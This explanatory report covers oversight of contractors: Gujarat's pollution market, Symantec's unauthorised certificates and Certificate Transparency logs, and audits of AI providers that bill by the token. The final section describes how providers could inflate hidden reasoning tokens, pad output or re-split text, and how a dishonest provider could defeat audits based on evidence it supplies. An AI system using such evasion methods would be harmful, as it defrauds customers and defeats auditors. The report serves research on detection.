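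GPCB capped the market group's total emissions and divided the cap into permits. It gave factories 80 per cent of the permits free and auctioned the rest. A factory that emitted 12 tonnes in a period but held permits for 10 had to buy permits for another 2 tonnes or pay a fine. A factory that could clean up cheaply could sell permits to one that couldn't. Each factory's limit was therefore the total weight of pollution its permits covered, not the concentration in a half-hour sample.

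The market group emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the comparison group. This is better evidence than the compliance rates, which measure different things. Factories in the market held enough permits in 99 per cent of cases, and only 66 per cent had complied with the concentration limits before the trial, but a factory in the market could comply by buying permits without polluting less. The researchers also estimate that the market reduced the cost of achieving any given level of emissions by 11 per cent.

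Continuous records also showed that GPCB had set the emissions limit too high. According to Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?*, GPCB first allowed the group 280 tonnes a month, assuming that every factory constantly ran at full capacity and at the highest legal concentration. As data came in, it cut the total in stages to 170 tonnes. So the fall in emissions was partly due to a tighter limit, not just better enforcement.

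### Checking the monitors

The monitors sat on the factories' own chimneys, so their readings were an independent record only if the factories couldn't alter them. A national panel drafted technical standards for these devices in 2013, and GPCB tested them at scale before opening the market. These monitors generally infer the amount of dust from an optical or electrical signal and need calibrating against samples taken by hand. Unannounced hand samples can also be used later to check whether a factory has blocked the sensor or changed its settings.

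Such checks matter for the trial's results as well as for enforcement. Both groups had monitors, but only factories in the market needed permits for every kilogram recorded, so they had more reason to tamper. If some did, part of the measured reduction was false, and the lottery wouldn't correct for it. Greenstone and colleagues interpret the low price of permits as a sign that factories could clean up cheaply, but cheap tampering would also have kept the price down.

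Monitors also sometimes sent no data, and the estimate ranges from 20 to 30 per cent depending on how the researchers filled those gaps. If an overseer counts a missing hour as zero emissions, a factory gains by disconnecting its monitor on a dirty day. Assuming high emissions for every missing hour instead gives the factory a reason to keep the monitor working.

*India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, a SciDev.Net article, reports that Gujarat was setting up a second market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra was developing one for sulphur dioxide.

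### Beyond factories and roads

Other overseers have good reason to choose and pay auditors themselves, because in Gujarat the same audit firms reported more truthfully when GPCB's reform took those decisions away from the factories. Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest exists wherever auditors check the companies that hire them, but caution that the size of the effect may differ in other industries.

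Back-checks are harder to copy because they work best when the second inspector can measure the same thing as the first. A road or a tree stump stays where it is, and pollution is similar enough from week to week for large differences to show up on average. But nobody can measure afterwards whether a man in England was wearing his electronic tag on a particular night in 2011. To check work like that, the second inspector has to use other records or be there with the first.

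Random assignment also costs more when auditors need months to understand a client's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest then assigning auditors for several years, but that gives an auditor and a client longer to become friendly. Specialised fields may have few qualified back-checkers who don't do business with the companies they would check.

Customers can be good monitors if overcharging costs them money, as it did the Javanese workers. But a man in prison has no reason to notice that a company is still billing for his electronic tag, because the government pays the bill.

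Both audit trials were short, and over a longer period auditors could have got to know the village officials well enough to take bribes, while the colleges in Gujarat could have started to collude with the auditors they checked. Taking the choice of auditor away from the contractor also does not protect the auditor from the government. Peru's logging inspectors did not work for the loggers, but the president could dismiss the head of their agency.

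## Certificate authorities and the public log that exposed unauthorised certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a *certificate*, a small file that links a domain name, such as google.com, to a cryptographic key that only the real site should hold. A company called a certificate authority signs the file, and the browser accepts it if the browser's maker trusts that authority.

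A certificate authority that gives a stranger a certificate for google.com lets the stranger pose as Google. According to Boing Boing (2017), the holder can also monitor traffic to and from the real site. The stranger would still have to get between the user and Google, for example by running a café's Wi-Fi, but the browser would then show no warning.

The contractors here are the certificate authorities, and the overseers are browser makers such as Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft. The main rules are the Baseline Requirements, which the authorities and browser makers write together in the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. An authority may issue a certificate only after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by emailing the domain's registered contact. The rules don't limit how many certificates an authority may issue to applicants who pass this check.

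### Why issuing quickly pays

A certificate authority spends almost nothing to sign one more certificate, but checking the applicant takes staff time and keeps the customer waiting. An authority that checks less can therefore sell more certificates at a lower cost, and the customer is unlikely to complain.

Symantec, a security company, bought its certificate business from VeriSign in 2010. By January 2015 it had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates, according to Google. It sold some of them through regional partners, which checked applicants and issued certificates under Symantec's name. Medin (2017) explains in *Symantec Response T*, a statement for the company, that the partners offered language skills, knowledge of local business and a physical presence.

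From 2014, four Symantec partners could still issue certificates for websites: CrossCert in South Korea, Certsuperior in Mexico, Certisign in Brazil and Certisur in Argentina. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of Symantec's failures, nothing in a certificate showed which partner had issued it.

Many of the unauthorised certificates were issued for testing and never sold, so they are weaker evidence of a profit motive than the Soviet whalers' bonuses. Symantec and its partners gained indirectly, by spending less on checks and supervision.

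### The google.com certificate

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a *pre-certificate* for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is a signed draft that an authority sends to a public log before issuing the final certificate. Mozilla treats a wrongly issued draft as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate.

*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the draft certificate in the logs. Since January 2015, Google's Chrome browser had required authorities to log Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority also verifies the customer's organisation. The draft came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think that anyone had used it against the public.

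Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google then found more, using only the logs "and a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec searched again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates across 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

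Most of the 2,458 certificates were less dangerous, because an unregistered domain has no real site to impersonate. The rules allowed some certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014. But Symantec's staff had also been issuing test certificates for other people's domains since January 2009. Symantec says it discovered the practice on 16 September 2015 because of an outside report. It dismissed three employees.

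These totals came from Symantec's own records. Authorities did not yet have to log ordinary certificates, so outsiders had no complete list to check the company's count against. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

### An organisation called "test" in Korea

That requirement helped to expose the next group of certificates, which the independent researcher Andrew Ayer found by searching the logs and reported on 19 January 2017. *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates* (Ayer, 2017) lists four certificates for example.com. ICANN, the internet body that owns the domain, told Ayer it had not authorised them. Two other certificates each covered eleven domains, from test.com to test11.com, most of which belonged to unrelated owners who were unlikely to have ordered a certificate together. Many more named the customer as an organisation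 called "test" in a Korean town also called "test".

Symantec found that it was responsible for 127 of the suspicious certificates, all issued by CrossCert. Thirty-one were still valid, and Symantec revoked them the next day.

Symantec's software had flagged the requests as suspicious. Without consulting Symantec, CrossCert's managers told their staff to override the flags because the certificates were for testing. Medin says most flags were false alarms, so clearing one was routine. An unusual run of overrides might still have stood out, but Mozilla found that Symantec had no process for reviewing them.

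### 127 or 30,000

In March 2017 Google announced that the number of affected certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec told its customers that the true figure was 127 and that nobody had been harmed. Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates* quotes the company calling Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading".

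Symantec and Google seem to have counted different things. Symantec counted certificates that CrossCert had issued for tests. Google's figure is close to the number of active certificates that depended on the four partners' checks, which totals 31,489 in the figures Symantec gave Mozilla in April. Google apparently considered a certificate improper if nobody could show that someone had done the required checks, even if it went to the right customer.

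Symantec's review of Certsuperior's work gives some idea of how many certificates were actually wrong. It found errors in 228 of the 4,316 certificates it examined, or about 5 per cent. This one partner's total is already higher than the figure of 127, but the errors Symantec describes, such as misspelled names, outdated place names and missing documents, are much less serious than issuing a certificate for someone else's domain. The review also relied on the partners' records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable.

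Google had its own interests in the case, since it owned google.com, ran some of the logs, and had a certificate authority under one of Symantec's. But Mozilla published its own list of Symantec's failures, and Symantec confirmed that the information was accurate. Mozilla struck out two allegations after hearing the company's answers.

Unlike the prosecutors in the British tagging case, browser makers did not have to prove dishonesty before they acted.

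### What the auditors had reported

Certificate authorities must have regular audits. Symantec also relied on audits to check whether its partners followed the rules. CrossCert paid its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform there.

The accountancy firm KPMG audited Symantec. Its reports for the year to November 2015 mentioned the test certificates, but by then Google had already exposed the google.com certificate and the testing had gone on for more than six years. The reports also noted employees with unauthorised access to the issuing systems and a failure to review system logs. They added that some large customers with their own authorities under Symantec's name lacked proper audits. Mozilla acknowledges that it raised no objection when it received the reports.

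The regional partners' audits had worse gaps, which Mozilla lists.

| Partner | Problem with its audits |
|---|---|
| CrossCert | The auditor left out some of the authorities under which CrossCert could issue certificates |
| Certsuperior | The auditor had no licence until 2016, when a licensed firm found untrained staff and an insecure network |
| Certisur | No auditor ever checked it against the Baseline Requirements |
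| Certisign | Its 2016 audit was overdue |

CrossCert narrowed its audit to save money, and the Korean arm of Ernst & Young did not mention this in its report. Symantec did not notice until 2017. Symantec also admits that it and KPMG failed to notice that some required audits were missing altogether.

Medin defends the audit of CrossCert for the year to June 2016, which reported no problems. CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates before June 2012 or after June 2016, so the auditor could not have found them in that period. This is a fair defence of that audit, but Symantec had no other way to learn what CrossCert did in the months after June 2016.

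Even an audit of the right months might have missed the certificates, because auditors check only samples, while Ayer could search every logged certificate for the word "test".

### How browser makers withdrew trust

Removing Symantec from the browsers immediately would also have harmed its customers. Its certificates accounted for 42 per cent of certificate checks in Firefox, although that figure overstates the share of sites at risk because it gives more weight to busy sites. Google also worried that so many warnings would teach people to ignore them. Some people in the public discussion still objected that the gradual plan hurt honest site owners, while others replied that nobody could safely trust any certificate from an authority that had broken the rules.

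Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) said that from about 17 April 2018 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which the company had to log every certificate it issued. From about 23 October 2018, Chrome would reject almost all the rest. Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox in May and October. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned owners that their sites would break unless they replaced their certificates in time.

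Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, instead of building new systems to win back trust. Losing browser trust can cost an authority far more than skipping checks saves, so even a modest chance of detection should deter it. But three years passed between the google.com certificate and the planned end of trust, and a very large authority might reasonably expect browser makers to hesitate before they stop accepting a third of the web's certificates.

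### How the log works

The logs follow a design called Certificate Transparency. Anyone can read them and authorities can add to them, but an operator who changes or deletes an old entry leaves mathematical evidence of it.

The design relies on *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. In these logs each hash is 32 bytes long, however large the data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

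The log's operator combines the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. For a log with eight certificates, the operator hashes each one, giving h1 to h8. It then joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12, and does the same with h3 and h4, h5 and h6, and h7 and h8. It pairs and hashes the results in the same way until only one hash, the root, is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h12345678 |
| Groups of four | h1234, h5678 |
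| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Single certificates | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

If someone alters certificate 3, h3 changes, which changes h34, h1234 and the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, which commits the operator to the exact contents of all eight certificates.

An authority joins this process before it issues a certificate:

1. It sends the pre-certificate to a log.
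2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set period, typically a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamp in the final certificate and gives that to the customer.
4. A visitor's browser checks the operator's signature on the timestamp.

The browser doesn't need to contact the log while the page loads. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the entry is in the log. If the operator can't supply it, that is evidence that the log isn't working as it should (Laurie, *Certificate Transparency*, 2013).

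### Proving that an entry is in the log

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log of eight, the operator supplies the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The checker hashes certificate 3 to get h3, then combines it with h4 to get h34. Combining that with h12 gives h1234, and combining that with h5678 gives a root. If this matches the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log. The checker doesn't need to see the other seven certificates.

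Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 16 entries needs four hashes, and a log of 32 needs five. Since 2^30 is just over a billion, a log of a billion entries needs at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The method also works when the number of entries is not a power of two. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), an early draft of the standard, splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length. The proof for an entry is the path within the part that holds it, followed by the root of the other part. The same rule applies to each smaller part until a single entry remains.

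### Proving that nobody rewrote the log

A different proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. Suppose someone saved the signed root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of h1234 joined with h56. The log now has eight certificates, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78.

The checker joins h1234 with h56 and should get the old root. It then joins h56 with h78 to get h5678, and joins h1234 with h5678, which should give the new root. If the operator had deleted or changed certificate 2 in the meantime, h1234 would be different in the new tree, and no single value of h1234 would produce both roots.

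The log's Merkle tree makes tampering detectable, but an authority could still hide a certificate by never sending it to a log. Researchers have proposed similar trees for checking the bills of AI providers that charge by the token.

### Why authorities log their certificates

Browser makers close that gap by requiring certificates to be logged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, sets out the aim that browsers refuse certificates that are not in a log, which in effect forces authorities to log them all. Chrome began requiring logging for Extended Validation certificates in 2015 and has required it for all new publicly trusted certificates since 2018.

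An authority can still sign a certificate without logging it, but Chrome will show a warning to anyone who visits a site that uses it. The certificate is therefore almost worthless to a paying customer and not much more useful to an impostor. Soviet whalers had no such reason to report their catch, because a whale counted equally towards their bonuses whether or not they reported it.

Timber in Peru also needs papers, but loggers could use papers for trees that didn't exist to pass off other timber. A certificate authority can't use one certificate's timestamp for another, because the log operator's signature covers the contents of one particular certificate.

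The rule protects only people whose software enforces it. An old browser, or an app that doesn't check for timestamps, could still accept an unlogged certificate.

### What a log can't show

A log shows that an authority issued a certificate, but not whether the domain's owner asked for it. Google could tell that the google.com certificate was unauthorised because it knew it had not ordered one. Ayer had to ask ICANN about example.com, and he did not try to contact the owners of the test domains. The logs also could not settle the dispute over 30,000 certificates, because a certificate looks the same whether or not CrossCert's staff made the phone call meant to verify the customer.

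Domain owners can make unauthorised log entries easier to spot by using Certification Authority Authorization, a system for publishing a list of the authorities they allow to issue certificates for their domains. An entry from any other authority is then suspicious. The list doesn't help if an approved authority issues a certificate the owner never requested, and it prevents a false certificate only if the authority checks the list before issuing one.

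Someone also has to read the log. CrossCert issued the example.com certificates on 14 July 2016, and Ayer reported them six months later. Symantec (2017) states that they were valid for less than a day before revocation, so the delay probably did little harm, but CrossCert kept issuing test certificates in the meantime.

Monitoring services can alert owners to new log entries for their domains, but these services also fail. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs such a service, disclosed in September 2025 that a Croatian authority called Fina had issued certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 address without permission for more than a year. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare's own monitoring had missed them.

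A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people. A victim's browser might get proof that a false google.com certificate is in the log, while Google sees a version without it. The two versions would have different roots, and Laurie points out that people can detect the deception by comparing roots and consistency proofs. Two different signed roots for a log of the same size would prove the deception to everyone else.

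This safeguard works only if people who saw different versions of the log compare them. Chrome adds another safeguard by requiring timestamps from at least two logs with different operators, so one dishonest operator is not enough to hide a certificate. The google.com pre-certificate, for example, was in logs run by Google and DigiCert.

### The logs in 2025 and 2026

Mozilla began to require proof of logging in the desktop version of Firefox in February 2025, which reduced the number of people who could be deceived with an unlogged certificate. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, announced in 2025 that it would close its older logs and move to a design that stores the tree as ordinary files. The new design is cheaper to run, which should make it easier to find enough independent log operators.

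In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and to 47 by 2029. Shorter lives limit how long an impostor can use a false certificate, which is also why Google proposed a nine-month limit for Symantec in 2017. But they will add many more entries to the logs. A site that needs two certificates a year under the 200-day limit will need about eight under the 47-day limit, so its owner will have about four times as many genuine entries to tell apart from false ones.

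## AI providers that charge by the token

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt. They usually charge by the *token*, a unit of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. The provider is the contractor, and the overseer is the customer or an auditor acting for customers. An AI customer normally has only the provider's own count of tokens, whereas domain owners can search a public log for certificates they never ordered.

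Each token a model generates takes computing power, so a price per token roughly follows the provider's costs. But a higher token count also brings the provider more money. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that the provider sees the whole process while the customer sees only what the provider chooses to share. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party can profit from actions that the other can't observe.

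### Tokens that the customer never sees

Many newer models write out long working before they answer. Providers charge for this working as output but typically show the customer only the answer and perhaps a summary of the working. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage report from OpenAI's o4-mini for a problem about the speed of a ship. Of the 2,950 output tokens listed, 2,624 (89 per cent) were hidden reasoning tokens.

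*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every token of the answer in four OpenAI models. Providers have legitimate reasons to hide this reasoning. Competitors could use it to train copies of the model, and it is full of false starts that many customers would not want to read.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens. A customer uses 100 million in a month, 90 per cent of them hidden, and the provider overstates the hidden count by 30 per cent.

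| | True count | Billed count |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens | 10 million | 10 million |
| Hidden tokens | 90 million | 117 million |
| Total | 100 million | 127 million |
| Charge | $1,000 | $1,270 |

The customer can count the visible tokens and will find that part of the bill correct. The extra $270 is almost pure profit, because the provider did no computing for it. The hidden share of the bill rises only from 90 to 92 per cent, which would not look odd for a reasoning model.

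Overstated token counts can cost heavy users large sums. One test of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of puzzles used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Wang and colleagues calculate that overstating the model's hidden tokens by 30 per cent could have added more than $12,000 to the bill.

### Three ways to raise the count

A provider can report tokens that its model never generated, as in the example. This billed over-delivery resembles the charges for tagging people who had no tag.

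A provider can also pad the output with tokens the customer doesn't need, by making the model write more or by adding cheap filler to its hidden reasoning. The token count is still accurate. Padding is less profitable than inventing tokens because the provider has to generate the text, but it is still profitable if a token sells for more than it costs to generate.

The provider can also report the same text as more tokens than the model generated. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much for the same word.

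Padding is the hardest of these to call a violation, because nobody knows exactly how much reasoning a question needs. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that providers have an incentive to choose the amount of reasoning strategically, but more reasoning can also improve an answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any undisclosed change that lengthens the billed output as manipulation, even if the provider says it improves quality. A provider could reasonably reply that it never promised short answers. How much counts as excess depends on what the two sides agreed, as with the tagging contracts.

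### Whether providers do this

These researchers have shown that providers would gain from inventing hidden tokens or re-splitting text to charge more, and that customers would struggle to notice, but none has shown that a commercial provider does it.

The closest evidence concerns padding, where a provider makes its answers longer than they need to be. Chen and colleagues send a service each question twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction makes less difference if the provider is already padding. On four open models, this method detected padding 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and it wrongly flagged honest services less than 2 per cent of the time.

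Chen and colleagues then tested 15 real services and flagged seven. If the false-positive rate were also 2 per cent here, they would expect to flag fewer than one by mistake, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But commercial services may differ from the models used to measure that rate. A provider might also have told its model to be thorough because customers prefer that. The researchers say only that the seven showed behaviour consistent with padding.

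They also cite an audit of commercial gateways, companies that pass customers' requests on to model providers, which found billing deviations of up to 62.8 per cent. That is a good reason to check bills, but a deviation can be a mistake, and it doesn't show that the model provider miscounted.

### CoIn: fingerprints of the hidden tokens

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that tests a model's hidden reasoning without revealing most of it. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then runs each token and each block through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The auditor chooses the embedding model so that the provider can't tailor it.

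The provider joins each token's numbers to those of its block to make a fingerprint. It puts the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, like the ones in certificate logs, and sends the root to the auditor. If a customer asks for an audit, the auditor picks tokens at random, and the provider must supply their fingerprints and the hashes that connect them to the root.

Suppose a provider generated 1,000 hidden tokens but billed for 1,300. It would have no fingerprints for the last 300, so it would have to make up text for them. The auditor looks for such filler with two small neural networks. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how relevant the block is to the final answer.

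By default, the auditor starts with 30 per cent of the blocks and samples a tenth of the tokens in each. If the scores are too low, the auditor checks more blocks one at a time, and flags the answer if the scores are still too low after it has checked every block. The customer can then ask the provider to justify the charge by showing the working.

The researchers tested CoIn on the visible reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, two on mathematics and one each on medicine, programming and general reasoning. They added the false tokens themselves, using anything from random words to passages of reasoning about other questions.

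The best average detection rate was 94.7 per cent, when the provider added three false tokens for every real one. That would turn the 90 million hidden tokens in the example bill into 360 million. When only 10 per cent of tokens were forged, the detection rate was 40.1 per cent, and the 30 per cent in the example is much closer to that case. Sun and colleagues reply that a provider has less to gain from small amounts of inflation, but a very large provider could still make a lot of money from them.

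CoIn also misjudges some genuine reasoning. The network comparing blocks with answers misjudged about 12 per cent of genuine examples, and the network comparing tokens with blocks misjudged about 17 per cent. Real reasoning includes failed attempts, which may have little to do with the final answer. These figures are not the audit's overall error rates, because it combines scores from several blocks, but a single flag is still weak evidence of fraud.

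Repeating the audit doesn't solve this by itself. If an audit wrongly flagged one honest answer in ten, ten audits of an honest provider would produce at least one false flag 65 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to show that a provider's answers fail more often than an honest provider's would.

CoIn needs the provider's cooperation and reveals some of the model's reasoning. With 256-token blocks, an honest provider had to expose fingerprints from 38 per cent of its blocks on average. The researchers tried to reconstruct the text from this material and recovered much of its meaning but little of its wording, so a provider might still worry about what competitors could learn.

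### PALACE: predicting the hidden length

Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, estimates how many hidden tokens an answer should have needed, using only the prompt and the answer. The provider first releases a set of prompts with their full working and answers. The auditor uses it to train a small language model to predict the length of the working. For each prediction ŷ of a true length y, the model receives a reward of

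max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y|/y)

If the working took 1,000 tokens, a prediction of 800 scores 0.8 and a prediction of 2,000 or more scores 0. The auditor trains a separate predictor for each subject because a programming task may need far more working than a medical question of the same length. A small classifier selects the predictor for each prompt.

The researchers tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. They counted a prediction of the reasoning's length as correct if it was within 33 per cent of the true figure. With one auditing model, 88 per cent of predictions were correct for general reasoning, 64 per cent for mathematics, 60 per cent for medicine and 58 per cent for programming. A simpler method that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer got 27 per cent right in mathematics, so the content of the text helps prediction.

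But a 33 per cent margin is too wide to catch the provider in the example from any single answer, because its 30 per cent excess would fall inside the margin even if the prediction were perfect.

Totals are more informative because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. With a slightly larger auditing model, the predicted total for a dataset was wrong by about 6 to 14 per cent, depending on the subject. An auditor who added up thousands of answers might therefore notice a 30 per cent excess. This works only if the customer's questions resemble those in the provider's dataset and that dataset is genuine. Wang and colleagues assume that someone can verify the dataset.

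### A running test for re-split text

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for whether a provider returns the right text but reports more tokens than the model generated. A trusted auditor sends prompts to the provider and receives the text and the reported tokens. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities for each possible next token.

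With these probabilities, the auditor can estimate the average number of tokens the model uses to write exactly that text. Suppose a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens nine times in ten and as three tokens otherwise, for an average of 2.1. If the provider reports four, the evidence of overcounting, E, is 4 − 2.1 = 1.9. For an honest provider, E is −0.1 nine times in ten and 0.9 once in ten, so its average is zero.

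The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λE)

λ sets how strongly the score reacts to extra tokens. The researchers used 0.07 for a small Llama model. If every answer had exactly one token too many, the score would grow by 7 per cent with each answer and pass 20 after 45 answers.

The auditor flags the provider if the score ever exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false accusation. If α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. An honest provider's score goes up and down, but its expected value stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the score had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever passing 20, the auditor could stop at that moment and have an average score above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The auditor can therefore check the score after every answer, for as long as necessary,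 without raising the risk of a false accusation above 5 per cent.

The guarantee requires λ to be small enough that one unusually short report can't make the score negative. The researchers chose λ using 400 honest answers from each model, so the guarantee depends on later answers not being much more extreme.

The simulated providers served Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, with prompts from a public chatbot website. The auditor detected dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, and sooner when the providers added more tokens. For each model, it raised no false flags in 150 audits of an honest provider. That result alone can't rule out a false-flag rate of up to about 2 per cent, which is still well below the 5 per cent limit.

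An auditor can also run the test on old bills that customers have saved, so a provider can't avoid detection by billing honestly once the audit starts. But the auditor needs to see the text, so the provider must hand over any hidden reasoning it billed for. Even then, the test can't show whether the reasoning was necessary or whether the model wrote it.

| | CoIn | PALACE | Statistical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
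| What it looks for | Missing or irrelevant hidden tokens | More hidden tokens than the answer should need | Text split into too many tokens |
| What the provider must supply | Fingerprints of its hidden tokens | Examples with full working | Text, reported tokens and model probabilities |
| Test data | Five datasets from DeepSeek-R1 | Four datasets from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model | Simulated providers with three open models |
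| Main result | 94.7 per cent detection when false tokens are three times the real ones | 58 to 88 per cent of predictions within 33 per cent | Detection after fewer than about 70 answers |

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider could defeat all three audits that relied on evidence it supplied. One of them failed to detect net inflation of 50.85 per cent. They conclude that auditors should check token counts against evidence outside the provider's control, such as a third party's own run of the model.

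### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor with a copy of the model can repeat some of the provider's work, but this isn't simple because a model doesn't always give the same output. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order may depend on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its most likely next token.

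*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal numbers instead of regenerating the text. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, because rounding affects the largest numbers least. It stores them as a polynomial with 128 two-byte coefficients and adds two bytes for decoding, which produces a 258-byte fingerprint.

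The auditor feeds the finished text into its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. This is much quicker than generating the text, because a model can process many tokens at once but generates them one at a time.

The auditor rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if the finer differences are too large. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 of these numbers. When the researchers secretly changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model always to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. When they used a different model, at least 125 differed. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests.

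Older methods were slower or less reliable. zkLLM gives a mathematical proof that the provider ran the model correctly, and SVIP uses an extra neural network to produce fingerprints. Ong and colleagues compare them for a model with 13 billion parameters.

| | zkLLM | SVIP | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored per token | 11 MB | 20 KB | 8 bytes |
| Provider's extra time per token | 986 seconds | 1.7 milliseconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
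| Time to check | 803 seconds | 5.6 milliseconds | 81 milliseconds |
| Honest work rejected | 0 per cent | 3 per cent | 0 per cent |
| False work accepted | 0 per cent | 4.41 per cent | 0 per cent |

At zkLLM's speed, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. TOPLOC's overhead is negligible by comparison, but it gives weaker evidence. A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the text through the right model, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues also found that small changes, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money, were hard to detect with TOPLOC.

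The paper's own method, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of words. A model usually picks each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the computer's random choices. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, the auditor can predict the provider's tokens. In the paper's tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where one didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

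The auditor scores how far each token is from the expected one and averages the scores over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, this method distinguished a model compressed to four bits per number from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and one was hard to distinguish when the provider and auditor used different chips. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, and an open-source version exists.

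This could make a false count hard to defend. A provider that billed for 1,300 tokens would have to produce 1,300 tokens that the model would have chosen with that seed. Filler from elsewhere or an unusual way of splitting "Damascus" into tokens would not match. But Karvonen and colleagues tested for faults and changes to the model, not for inflated bills.

The auditor needs to repeat only a random sample of answers, but the provider must commit to its tokens before it learns which answers the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could report honestly on only those answers.

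A mismatch can be accidental, so it isn't proof of dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at the AI company Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its model put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes making a model's output repeatable by checking tokens in a fixed order and redoing any that don't match before the customer sees them. Auditors would then have fewer innocent differences to allow for.

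### Who can run the model again

According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), auditing is straightforward when the model is fully public. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and repeat a provider's work. But the biggest concerns about hidden tokens involve companies that keep both the model and its working secret. Such a company would have to give an auditor access to both.

A trusted auditor could work on the provider's premises, as PwC's staff did when they examined the tagging companies' systems. The auditor would have to confirm that the test machine runs the same model that serves customers, and would need the exact instructions that the provider adds to each prompt. If those instructions ask for long answers, the recomputation will match, and the auditor will still have to decide whether the answers are padded.

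### Signed receipts and trusted hardware

Another option is for a protected part of a chip in the provider's computer to certify the count. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called TokenProv that can use such hardware. The chip signs a statement linking the input, the approved program and the result, and the provider can't alter the statement without invalidating the signature. Customers then have to trust the chip's maker and whoever approved the program, rather than the provider's word for the count.

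TokenProv also covers brokers, which choose a provider for each request and send the customer a combined bill. Suppose an AI agent, a program that calls models repeatedly to finish a task, makes one cheap call and one expensive call. A dishonest broker could bill for the expensive call twice and leave out the cheap one. Each receipt on the bill would be genuine, and the receipts would add up to the total.

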